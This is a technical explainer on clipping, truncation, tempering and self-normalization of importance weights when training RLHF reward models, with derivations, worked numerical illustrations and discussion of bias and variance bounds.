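# Clipping, truncation, self-normalization and tempering of importance weights in reward model losses

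## Why reward models are trained with weights, and why the weights vary so much

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Usually, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model and ask annotators which they prefer. They use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model step by step so that its responses score higher.

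A policy is a model that writes responses. The data policy, π1, wrote the responses that annotators labelled, and is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The target policy, πi, is a later model that has already been through some reinforcement learning, and the reward model now has to score its responses accurately. Importance weighting lets data from π1 stand in for data from πi by weighting each labelled example by the ratio of its probability under πi to its probability under π1. The correction is exact in principle, but with text the weights span many orders of magnitude and a few examples can outweigh the rest, so practitioners usually alter the weights before using them.

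### The two losses

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt s, the response a_w that the annotator preferred, and the response a_l that lost. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the training loss from it. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network to output, so one writes p_i = exp(r_i) with an unrestricted score r_i. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) then gives

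P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores, the margin, affects the probability. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices:

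L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l) ) ],

with θ for the parameters of the reward model. A pair with equal scores costs log 2, about 0.69. A pair in the right order with a margin of 3 costs about 0.05, and the same margin in the wrong order costs about 3.05. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin always lies between −1 and 0, so in unweighted training no single pair can pull on its own margin with a force greater than 1, however badly the model has ordered it. Weights remove that protection.

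Some datasets have no pairs. An annotator marks a single response as good or bad, or a program checks whether an answer is correct. The reward model then learns by binary classification. With a label z of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

−[ z log σ(r(s, a)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(s, a))) ].

Here the score has an absolute meaning, since σ(r) is the predicted probability that the response is good, and adding a constant to every score does change the predictions. Lambert also describes a version for correct and incorrect solutions that applies this loss at every token of the response, with the label of the whole response copied onto each one. (A token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which a language model writes.)

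### The policy moves and the data do not

Both losses are averages over responses from the data policy π1, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores responses from a policy πi that changes with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that, with more data from π1, the fitted reward model approaches the best available approximation to human preferences on responses from π1. That may not be the best approximation on responses from πi. The two can differ only if the network cannot fit the true preferences everywhere, and when they do, more data from π1 will not close the gap.

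*MetaRM* (2024) reports that as reinforcement learning shifts a model's outputs, the reward model fails to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, and the spread of its score differences shrinks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats the reward model's growing inaccuracy as a common problem of RLHF and adapts the reward model to responses from the latest policy. The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect fresh preference labels after some number of policy updates. Collecting labels takes time and money, whereas weighting requires no new responses or labels, only the probabilities that the two policies give to responses already in the dataset.

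### Deriving the weight

The average of a quantity f under a distribution P1 is the sum of P1(x) f(x) over all x. Multiplying and dividing each term by P0(x), the probability of x under another distribution P0, gives the sum of P0(x) [P1(x) / P0(x)] f(x). This is the average under P0 of f multiplied by the importance weight, P1(x) / P0(x).

In a preference dataset, x is the whole triple. Its probability under a policy π is a product of four terms: the probability of the prompt, the probability of each response given the prompt, and the probability that the annotator prefers a_w to a_l. The weight is therefore

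w = [P(s) πi(a_w|s) πi(a_l|s) P(a_w preferred|s)] / [P(s) π1(a_w|s) π1(a_l|s) P(a_w preferred|s)].

The prompt term cancels because both policies answer prompts from the same source. The label term cancels because an annotator judges two texts, and the verdict on two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. What remains is

w = [πi(a_w|s) πi(a_l|s)] / [π1(a_w|s) π1(a_l|s)],

and the weighted loss is

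L(θ) = −E[ w log σ( r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l) ) ],

where the average now runs over pairs from π1. If πi makes the preferred response three times likelier and the rejected one half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, so it carries no information about which of them won. For a singly labelled response the same argument gives w = πi(a|s) / π1(a|s), one ratio where a pair has two.

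These terms cancel only if they are the same in both stages. If the prompts change between the stages, the weight needs to include the ratio of prompt probabilities. It also needs the ratio of label probabilities if a new group of annotators with different tastes will judge the target policy.

The denominator of the weight is the data policy's probability for the response. Ackermann and colleagues list the need to know this probability for every response in the dataset as a limitation, since it rules out preference data of unknown origin. Even when the model is known, the probability can be wrong if the system used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the rest. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, in policy-gradient training (the reinforcement learning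 stage), the ratio has to use the rescaled distribution that the token was drawn from, rather than the model's full distribution. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their pairs at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Support on paper and in the sample

The derivation divides by π1, so it holds only if π1 gives positive probability to every response that πi can produce. Statisticians call this a support condition. Language models satisfy it automatically, as Ackermann and colleagues note, because they compute token probabilities with a softmax function, whose outputs are never exactly zero. (Top-p sampling breaks the condition, since the discarded tokens do get zero.)

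This condition guarantees a correct average only over infinitely many samples, and no weight can bring in a response that is missing from a finite dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which reproduced an early RLHF system for summarizing Reddit posts, reports an extreme case. Two of its runs with a one-billion-parameter model ended with summaries that ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred fewer than 20% of them to the human-written references. The supervised model gives such summaries a positive probability but will practically never write one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the supervised model, which is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the new policy's responses, was around 50 in one run and 85 in the other. A log-ratio of 50 means that a response is about 5 × 10²¹ times more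 likely under the new policy than under the supervised model.

### Why the weights explode

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight is a product of per-token ratios, and its logarithm, the log-weight, is a sum:

log w = Σ log[ πi(token) / π1(token) ], over all tokens of both responses,

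where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the terms vary independently, their variances add up, so the variance of the log-weight grows in proportion to the total length. Exponentiating turns that steady growth into a huge spread. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, discuss the same product in policy-gradient training under an older name, the "Curse of the Horizon": small shifts in per-token probabilities compound until a few samples dominate each update. The spread is also lopsided. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, as Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, stress for policy gradients, so the damage comes from text that the data policy found unlikely and happened to write anyway.

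The standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

*PipelineRL* (2025) describes the effective sample size as the number of samples from the target policy that would be as useful as the weighted samples from the data policy. Four pairs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4, while four pairs with weights 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.06. Li and colleagues show that as the dataset grows, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the dataset size, tends to 1 / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target policy from the data policy, which equals the variance of the weights.

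### An illustration

Responses in the summarization runs of Huang and colleagues are 53 tokens long, so a pair of that length has 106 tokens. For illustration, we assume that the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, which makes a typical token up to about 35% more likely or 26% less likely under the new policy. The log-weight of a pair is the sum of its 106 log-ratios, so its variance is 106 × 0.09 = 9.54.

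Importance weights must average 1 under the data policy, because the probabilities of the target policy sum to 1. If the log-weight is normally distributed with variance v, its mean must therefore be −v/2, the mean squared weight is exp(v), and the effective fraction of the data is exp(−v). With v = 9.54, the mean log-weight is −4.77 and the effective fraction is about 0.00007. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs. Under these assumptions, a dataset of that size would have an effective sample size of about 20. The median weight would be below 0.01, the largest would typically be near 10,000, and about 280 pairs (0.1% of the data) would hold half of the total weight.

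The result depends strongly on length, with the same 0.3 per token throughout:

| Labelled example | Total tokens | Variance of log-weight | Effective number out of 278,496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response of 53 tokens | 53 | 4.77 | about 2,360 |
| Pair of 32 and 30 tokens | 62 | 5.58 | about 1,050 |
| Pair of 53 tokens each | 106 | 9.54 | about 20 |
| Pair of 106 tokens each | 212 | 19.08 | about 0.001 |

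The second row uses the median lengths of preferred and rejected summaries in the human-labelled summarization data, and the last row uses the cap on response length in the chatbot experiments of Ackermann and colleagues. Between the first row and the third, the effective number drops by a factor of more than 100 because a Bradley-Terry loss includes two responses' log-ratios and a classification loss includes only one. The assumed value of 0.3 matters just as much, since at 0.1 the same 53-token pairs would have an effective number of about 96,000.

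Real weights probably vary more than the log-normal ones. Li and colleagues measured per-token ratios during policy-gradient training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the effective fraction fell below one half when the mean log-ratio was only −0.15. Under the normal formula, that would happen at −0.35. A few tokens with very large ratios caused the earlier drop.

The assumed shift between the policies is also mild, corresponding to a KL divergence of about 2.4 per response, compared with 50 and 85 in the two failed summarization runs. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the effective sample size of n samples is at most n / exp(KL), whatever the distribution of the weights. At a divergence of 50, a few hundred thousand responses have an effective sample size far below one.

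A practitioner who computes the effective sample size from the observed weights may not notice how severe the problem is. The formula never gives less than 1. In the 20-pair illustration it would usually give a few hundred, because the pairs that contribute most to the average squared weight are so rare that a dataset of this size would probably contain none of them.

Practitioners narrow the spread in several ways. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. Dropping sets those weights to zero instead, which removes the pairs from the loss. Tempering raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, which multiplies the variance of the log-weight by η². A relative weight has a mixture of the data and target distributions in its denominator, so it cannot exceed a fixed bound. Self-normalization divides the weights by their sum over the dataset, a batch or a prompt, which fixes their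 total. A length-normalized weight is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in a response, so length alone no longer makes the weight extreme.

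## When changing the weights biases the learned reward

An estimate of an average is biased if its expected value differs from the true average. Altering the weights almost always biases the weighted loss. For example, if a cap reduces a weight of 500 to 10, the expected weighted loss of a given reward model no longer equals its average loss on the target policy's responses. But developers use the loss only to find the parameters that minimize it. The reward model itself is biased if, with unlimited data, training converges to scores other than those that best fit the target policy's responses. A loss can be wrong at every parameter setting and still be minimized by the parameters that produce the best-fitting scores.

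### Weights that treat both responses alike

Take two responses to one prompt, a1 and a0. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that annotators prefer a1 with probability p = σ(Δ*), where Δ* is the true difference in reward. Write Δ for the reward model's margin, r(a1) − r(a0), and give the pair a positive weight u that stays the same whichever response wins. The expected loss on the pair is

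u × [ −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) ].

The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so it cannot move the bracket's minimum. The derivative with respect to Δ is u(σ(Δ) − p), which is zero only at Δ = Δ*. The full loss sums these terms over all pairs, so a reward model that reproduces every Δ* minimizes it whatever the weights. The course slides *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) show more generally that, for any input, the extra loss of a wrong model is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, which is never negative. The same reasoning covers the classification loss if good and bad labels of the same response get the same weight. If some weights are zero, the true reward still minimizes the loss, but other rewards may tie with it because nothing constrains the scores on the pairs with zero weight.

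The result goes back to work on covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use but the labels for a given input do not. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) proved that in large samples the ratio of the two input densities is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting reproduces the true label probabilities. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weight lies between the two.

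Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) strengthened the second half of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, under correct specification and some regularity conditions, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor once the dataset is large enough. One of their examples is logistic regression, the family to which the Bradley-Terry loss belongs, with training inputs on a sphere and test inputs on a shifted copy of it. The unweighted fit still converges to the right answer, although the two spheres barely intersect and importance weights therefore do not exist.

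### What happens when the model cannot fit

Suppose that responses come in three lengths, short, medium and long, and that their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Annotators therefore prefer a medium response to either alternative 73% of the time. The reward model can only compute r = θ × length, with lengths coded as 0, 1 and 2. The data policy writes short responses nine times as often as long ones, the target policy does the reverse, and both write medium ones equally often. The correct weight is then 1/9 for a short–medium pair and 9 for a medium–long pair. Leaving out short–long pairs for simplicity, the fitted slope is:

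| Weights | Short–medium pairs | Medium–long pairs | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +0.78 |
| Capped at 1 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Capped at 3 | 1/9 | 3 | −0.47 |
| Exact | 1/9 | 9 | −0.78 |

Without weights, the reward model favours longer responses, which is right for most of the data policy's pairs but wrong for most of the target policy's. Each cap leads to a different learned reward, and more data would not remove these differences. A model with a separate score for each length would learn scores of 0, 1 and 0 (up to a constant) in all four rows.

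Ackermann and colleagues built a similar case to illustrate their method. Their "responses" were points in a square, the true reward was a function with many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too few to capture the peaks. They retrained the reward model with unaltered importance weights after every 200,000 samples, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. With a single unweighted reward model, the true reward rose and then fell.

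### Weights on one response only

The argument for symmetric weights fails if the weight depends on which response won. Suppose that each pair gets only the weight of its preferred response, u(a_w). When a1 wins, which happens with probability p, the weight is u(a1), and when a0 wins it is u(a0). The expected loss becomes

−p u(a1) log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) u(a0) log σ(−Δ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

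σ(Δ) / σ(−Δ) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u(a1) / u(a0)],

and taking logarithms,

Δ = Δ* + log u(a1) − log u(a0).

The reward model learns the true reward plus log u, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, so this bias is a different problem from misspecification.

With u = πi/π1, the extra term is log(πi/π1), so the reward model learns to give higher rewards to responses that the target policy already produces more often than the data policy does. If annotators are indifferent between two responses, and reinforcement learning has made one ten times more likely without changing the probability of the other, the learned margin is log 10, about 2.3. The reward model then predicts that 91% of annotators prefer the response that became more likely.

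This effect can outweigh the labels. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the data policy. If a policy has fully converged on an old reward r̂ under this penalty, log(πi/π1) equals r̂/β plus a constant for each prompt. A reward model retrained with one-sided weights would therefore learn r* + r̂/β, where r* is the true reward. At β = 0.05, the value that Ackermann and colleagues used, the old reward, including its errors, would count 20 times as much as the annotators' preferences. The direction of the effect does not depend on full convergence, which is an idealization. Weighting only the rejected response reverses the sign of the r̂/β term, so the reward model penalizes what the policy has learned to do.

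For a general weight u(a_w, a_l), the added term is log u(a1, a0) − log u(a0, a1). A practitioner can therefore check any scheme by swapping the two responses and seeing whether the weight changes. Clipping each response's ratio separately and multiplying the results passes this check, unless the preferred and rejected responses have different caps.

Weights that depend on the label cause a similar shift in other losses. In a classification loss, multiplying the weight of good labels by 3 adds log 3 to every score, which does not change the rankings. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a regression version, in which each response has a noisy numerical reward and the weight grows exponentially with that noisy reward. Noise that raises the reward gets more weight than noise that lowers it, so the fit converges to the true reward plus a shift. The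 shift is the same for every response because the noise has the same distribution everywhere. Weights built from policy ratios do not produce a uniform shift like this.

A symmetric weight can pass the swapping test without being a correct importance weight. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. WPO multiplies the loss of each pair by πi(a_w) πi(a_l), without dividing by the data policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects for the change of policy only if the data policy was uniform over responses. In their experiments, WPO still had a higher win rate than DPO in three of six settings, most of them run with a single random seed, but this is evidence about DPO rather than reward models.

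### The error from a finite dataset

With exact weights the large-sample answer is right, but the noise may be intolerable. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on it. Let L_i be the expected loss on the target policy's pairs, θ̃ the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on N labelled pairs, and θ* the best parameters available. If no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

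L_i(θ̃) − L_i(θ*) ≤ 4 W R_N + W C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) ).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the reward model's margins. It measures how well the network could match N random plus and minus signs, and it shrinks as N grows if the network's parameters have limited size. C is the largest possible loss on a single pair, which equals log(1 + exp(2B)) if scores always lie between −B and B. The largest weight, W, multiplies both terms because the proof treats the weighted loss as a new loss, which can be W times as large and W times as steep as the original.

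With scores between −5 and 5, C is about 10. For the 278,496 pairs in their experiments and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.05 W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once W exceeds about 13. In the log-normal illustration above, the largest weight was near 10,000.

Ackermann and colleagues note that a smaller W tightens the bound. Capping the weights reduces W, but the bound then applies to the minimizer of the capped loss, which converges to a different reward when the model is misspecified. Their language-model experiments used altered weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the reward models trained there.

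The largest weight is also a poor measure of the noise. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost indistinguishable, but the weight grows without limit in the tails. Very large weights occur only where both distributions have almost no probability, and the mean squared weight is about 1.0025.

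The post explains a paper by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, which replaces the largest weight with this second moment, E[w²]. For a single fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the true loss exceeds the weighted average over N samples by at most

2W ln(1/δ) / (3N) + √( 2 E[w²] ln(1/δ) / N ).

W now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/N. In the main term, N / E[w²] is the large-sample effective sample size, so the error is roughly what an unweighted dataset of that size would give.

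The difference is large in practice. Capping the weights at 10,000 in the log-normal illustration, which has 278,496 pairs, makes both kinds of bound apply and gives a second moment of about 1,000. At δ = 0.05, the standard bound, which uses the largest weight, allows an error of about 26 on a loss that cannot exceed 1, while the bound that uses the second moment allows about 0.22. Both bounds cover only the noise for one fixed reward model. Choosing the best of many models adds a term for the size of the family, and the cap adds bias.

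For weights with no upper limit, Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only a finite second moment, but the error shrinks more slowly, as N to the power −3/8 instead of −1/2. They also prove that, under mild conditions, there is a small but fixed probability that the weighted loss of some model in the family is wrong by at least √((E[w²] − 1) / (4N)). No proof could therefore remove the dependence on the second moment. In their synthetic classification experiment, the second moment is finite only if the training data's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 of the target's. Weighting worked well at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still near 50% with 5,000 examples.

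The second moment of the weights also bounds the error that can result from leaving them out. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a reward model trained without weights, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its error in the average reward of the target policy is at most √E[w²] times its root-mean-square error on the training distribution. For single responses of 53 tokens in the log-normal illustration, √E[w²] is about 11. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the data policy's responses could then become an error of 0.54 in the target policy's average reward. In this worst case, the reward model's errors are concentrated on the responses that the target policy has made more likely. Still, an unweighted reward model is least trustworthy when E[w²] is large, which is also when exact weights are noisiest.

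Altered weights are a compromise between these two errors. For any weight u substituted for the importance weight w, Cortes and colleagues bound the error in a model's estimated loss by the sum of a bias, |E[(w − u) × loss]|, and a noise term proportional to the root mean square of u × loss. If the reward model is correctly specified and u is symmetric, this bias in the estimated loss can be large even though the learned reward converges to the truth.

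### Can a large network represent any reward?

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so expressive that they are usually close to correctly specified. If that were true of reward models, altering symmetric weights would do no lasting harm, and there would be little reason to use weights at all.

However, no network can fix the part of the problem that comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose half of the annotators score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Any single set of scores that fits the first two figures predicts 83% for the third. The best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair occurs, and therefore on the weights.

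*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways not captured in the reward model's inputs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is in effect their average win rate against the other responses in the pool, so changing the pool can change the ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies of some responses changes the reward learned by standard training, and proposes a weighted loss that is robust to such copies. Its weights correct for duplication rather than a change of policy, but both problems arise because the learned reward depends on which responses are in the pool.

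Limited data is a further obstacle. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for logistic regression requires a sample size of order d⁴ or more, where d is the number of parameters. For a linear model on 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹² comparisons, though they concede that far fewer may be enough. The guarantee also assumes that the loss has a single minimum. A network with a billion parameters, trained on a few hundred thousand pairs, meets neither condition. Many different reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, so training may not find the true one even though it is among them.

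Labels without noise cause a different problem. Ackermann and colleagues labelled their pairs with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement, and the response with the higher gold score always won. The true probability of preferring that response is then 1, and the loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite reward minimizes it, not even the gold scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) analyses when this happens with ordinary comparison data. Human labels can cause the same problem when each pair has only one label, because a sufficiently flexible network can then fit every label with near certainty, including the mistaken ones.

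When the loss has no finite minimum, the learned reward depends on when training stops. If the network can adjust the margin Δ of a pair with weight w independently of all others, gradient descent increases Δ at the rate w / (1 + exp(Δ)), so after a long time t it is approximately log(wt). Whenever training stops, a pair with weight 100 has a margin about 4.6 larger than a pair with weight 1. In a real network the pairs share parameters, so heavily weighted pairs also affect the scores of the others. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) likewise finds that weights affect how well a network generalizes after a finite number of steps, although the effect fades in very long training.

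Noise-free labels can also hide the bias from one-sided weights. If a1 always beats a0, a weight on the preferred response only rescales the pair's loss, and the optimal margin is infinite, so the log u term does not shift it. Some of the bias reappears when the network cannot distinguish similar pairs with opposite labels. An experiment with gold labels could therefore make a one-sided scheme look much safer than it would be with human annotators, who disagree about close comparisons.

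## Clipping large weights and dropping them

Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, c), where c is a cap that the practitioner chooses. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the clipped loss is

L_c(θ) = −E[ min(w, c) log σ( r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l) ) ],

where the average runs over pairs from the data policy. Swapping the two responses leaves w unchanged, so it also leaves min(w, c) unchanged, and clipping the weight of a pair avoids the bias that comes from weighting one response only. What clipping changes is the mix of pairs that the loss averages over.

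### What a clipped loss averages over

Write p0(x) for the probability of a pair x under the data policy and p1(x) for its probability under the target policy, so that w = p1/p0. Multiplying p0 by the clipped weight gives

p0(x) × min(p1(x)/p0(x), c) = min(p1(x), c·p0(x)).

Up to a constant factor, the clipped loss is therefore the average loss under a distribution proportional to min(p1, c·p0). This distribution is proportional to the target policy's for pairs that the target policy makes at most c times as likely as the data policy does, and to the data policy's for all other pairs. A very large cap gives exact weighting, and a cap below the smallest weight gives every pair the same weight, which is equivalent to unweighted training.

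The average weight is 1 before clipping and less than 1 afterwards. The difference is the lost mass,

D = 1 − E[min(w, c)],

and it limits the harm. If C is the largest possible loss on one pair, the clipped loss falls short of the true target loss L by something between 0 and C·D. Let θ_c minimize the clipped loss and θ* the target loss. Then

L(θ_c) ≤ L_c(θ_c) + C·D ≤ L_c(θ*) + C·D ≤ L(θ*) + C·D,

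so clipping costs at most C·D in target loss, even if the reward model is misspecified. D itself is never larger than the target probability that w exceeds c. It equals that probability minus c times the corresponding probability under the data policy, since the pairs above the cap still count for something.

In return, clipping makes the weights much less noisy. The square of min(w, c) is at most c times min(w, c), and min(w, c) averages at most 1, so the second moment of the clipped weights is at most c. The second moment sets the main noise term in the bound of Cortes and colleagues, so for one fixed reward model and N pairs, the noise is at most of order C√(c/N), however heavy the tail of the original weights.

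Clipping also gives the smallest second moment, for a given average, of any method that replaces each weight w with a value u between 0 and w. The clipped weight is min(w, c), with c chosen to give that average. Because the average of u is fixed, minimizing the second moment is equivalent to minimizing the average of u² − 2cu, which can be done separately for each pair. The minimum is at u = c if w ≥ c, and at u = w otherwise.

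Clipping shifts training away from the prompts where the policy has changed most, as well as from individual responses with large weights. Exact weights average 1 on every prompt, but clipped weights average less, and the shortfall is largest on those prompts.

### The trade in numbers

The log-normal illustration from the first section has 278,496 pairs of 106 tokens each. The log-weight has a variance of 9.54 under both policies, with a mean of −4.77 under the data policy and +4.77 under the target policy. A cap of 528, the square root of the number of pairs, has a logarithm of 6.27, which is 0.49 standard deviations above the target mean, so 31% of the target probability lies above the cap. A cap of e, about 2.72, has a logarithm of 1, which is 1.22 standard deviations below the target mean, so 89% of the target probability lies above it.

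| Cap | Pairs above the cap | Target probability above the cap | Lost mass | Second moment | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 13,900 | 20 |
| 528 | 49 | 31% | 22% | 113 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 335 | 52% | 40% | 24 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 79% | 68% | 1.8 | 16,000 |
| 2.72 | 8,600 | 89% | 80% | 0.34 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 17,100 | 94% | 88% | 0.09 | 48,000 |

Clipping the weights of 49 pairs raises the effective number of pairs from 20 to 1,500. Those 49 pairs represent 31% of what the target policy would produce, but they hold 12% of the total weight after clipping. All figures are large-sample values.

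Lowering the cap raises the effective sample size, but only because it makes the weighted data more like the original data. Choosing the cap by effective sample size alone would always lead to no correction, so the choice also has to account for the weight lost to clipping.

The guarantee on the target loss is weak at these values. With C at about 10, as before, a lost mass of 22% allows an excess loss of 2.2, while a reward model that scores all responses equally has a loss of only 0.69. The excess reaches 2.2 only if the loss is at its maximum on all the lost mass. If the average loss there were 0.69, the clipped loss would understate the target loss by about 0.15.

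### Choosing the cap

Ionides (2008) proposed a cap that grows as the square root of the sample size. With c = √N, one pair contributes at most C/√N to the average loss, and the noise is at most of order C × N^(−1/4). Both shrink to zero as N grows, and so does the lost mass, because the cap keeps rising. The estimate therefore converges to the right value even if the unclipped weights have an infinite second moment.

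If that second moment is finite, the lost mass D is at most E[w²] / (4√N), because the excess w − c is never larger than w²/(4c) and the rule sets c = √N. This bound falls at the same rate as ordinary sampling error. In the illustration it is 13,900 / (4 × 528), or about 6.6, which is uninformative because D cannot exceed 1. Reducing the lost mass to 1% would take a cap of about 75,000, which the square-root rule reaches only with more than five billion pairs. The rule depends only on the number of pairs, so it gives a cap of 528 for this dataset whether the target policy is almost identical to the data policy or very different from it. It is a reasonable starting point, but the lost mass still needs checking.

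That check takes little computation. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) points out that a practitioner can estimate the lost mass by averaging the clipped weights over the data and subtracting the result from 1. The cap keeps this average stable. In the illustration, the estimate at a cap of 528 would be 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02. The effective sample size computed from raw weights does not reveal this loss. The check requires correct absolute probabilities. If the data came from top-p sampling and the weights use the model's full distribution, the exact weights need not average 1, so subtracting the clipped average from 1 no longer estimates the lost mass.

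Wang and Goel also warn against choosing the cap by cross-validation, because their validation objective becomes very noisy when the cap is large. A similar difficulty arises with reward models. In the illustration, even a validation set as large as the training set would have an effective size of about 20 pairs with exact weights. Clipping the weights makes validation more stable, but each cap then averages the loss over a different distribution, so the losses are not comparable across caps.

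### Dropping pairs and raising small weights

Dropping sets every weight above c to zero. The remaining data then represent the target policy restricted to pairs with w ≤ c, and all the target probability on pairs above the cap is lost. In the illustration, dropping at 528 loses 31% of the target probability and leaves an effective sample size of about 2,000, while clipping at about 210 loses the same share and leaves about 2,600.

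Dropping pairs can also push the learned reward the wrong way, because it removes the pairs that carry information about the responses the policy has moved toward. In the three-length example of the previous section, exact weights gave a slope of −0.78, no weights gave +0.78, and a cap of 3 gave −0.47. Dropping pairs with weights above 3 removes every medium–long pair, since these have a weight of 9. Only short–medium pairs remain, in which annotators usually prefer the longer response, and the fitted slope is +1. This is further from the correct slope than the result with no weights.

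Dropping makes more sense when a huge ratio indicates an error. If the developer computed the data policy's probability with the wrong prompt format, for example, the ratio may be enormous only because of that mistake. Clipping would still give that pair the highest weight in the dataset, while dropping removes it.

A lower floor, max(w, f), raises weights below f to f and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it does not reduce variance or protect against a few dominant pairs. It keeps some of the data policy's distribution in the training mix. In the illustration, the median weight is 0.008, and a floor of 0.1 would raise the weights of 79% of the pairs. Combined with a cap of 10, those pairs would hold 20% of the total weight, although the target policy would produce such pairs only 1% of the time. Using a floor is a decision about which responses matter, and it may suit a developer whose reward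 model must still score responses like the old ones.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training in which the weight of each response is kept between a floor of 1/ζ and a cap of ζ. The paper's error bounds grow by a factor of ζ², so ζ = 10 would call for about 100 times as many training steps. The best value is ζ = 1, at which every weight equals 1 and the correction disappears. Much of this result is explained by the paper's assumptions that each prompt has one correct response, that the model is linear in fixed features, and that some choice of parameters separates every correct token from its alternatives by a margin. That choice is right for every prompt, so weights cannot improve on it. The result agrees with the theory of correctly specified models, but it does not support removing weights when the reward model cannot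 fit the true preferences everywhere.

### Clipping the pair or each response

The weight of a pair is the product of two ratios, one for each response. A practitioner can cap either the product or each ratio before multiplying. Suppose the ratios are 100 and 0.01. Their product is 1, so capping the product at 10 doesn't change it. Capping each ratio at 10 instead gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the correct weight, even though a weight of 1 would not have destabilized the loss.

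In the illustration, capping each response's weight at 23 limits the pair's weight to 528, the same maximum as before, but raises the lost mass from 22% to 41% and leaves an effective number of about 2,000. A cap of 100 on the product loses about as much mass, 40%, but leaves an effective number of 4,200. One advantage of capping each response is that, for any one prompt, the weighted pairs look like two independent draws from a single policy proportional to min(πi, c·π1), whereas a cap on the product makes each response's weight depend on its partner.

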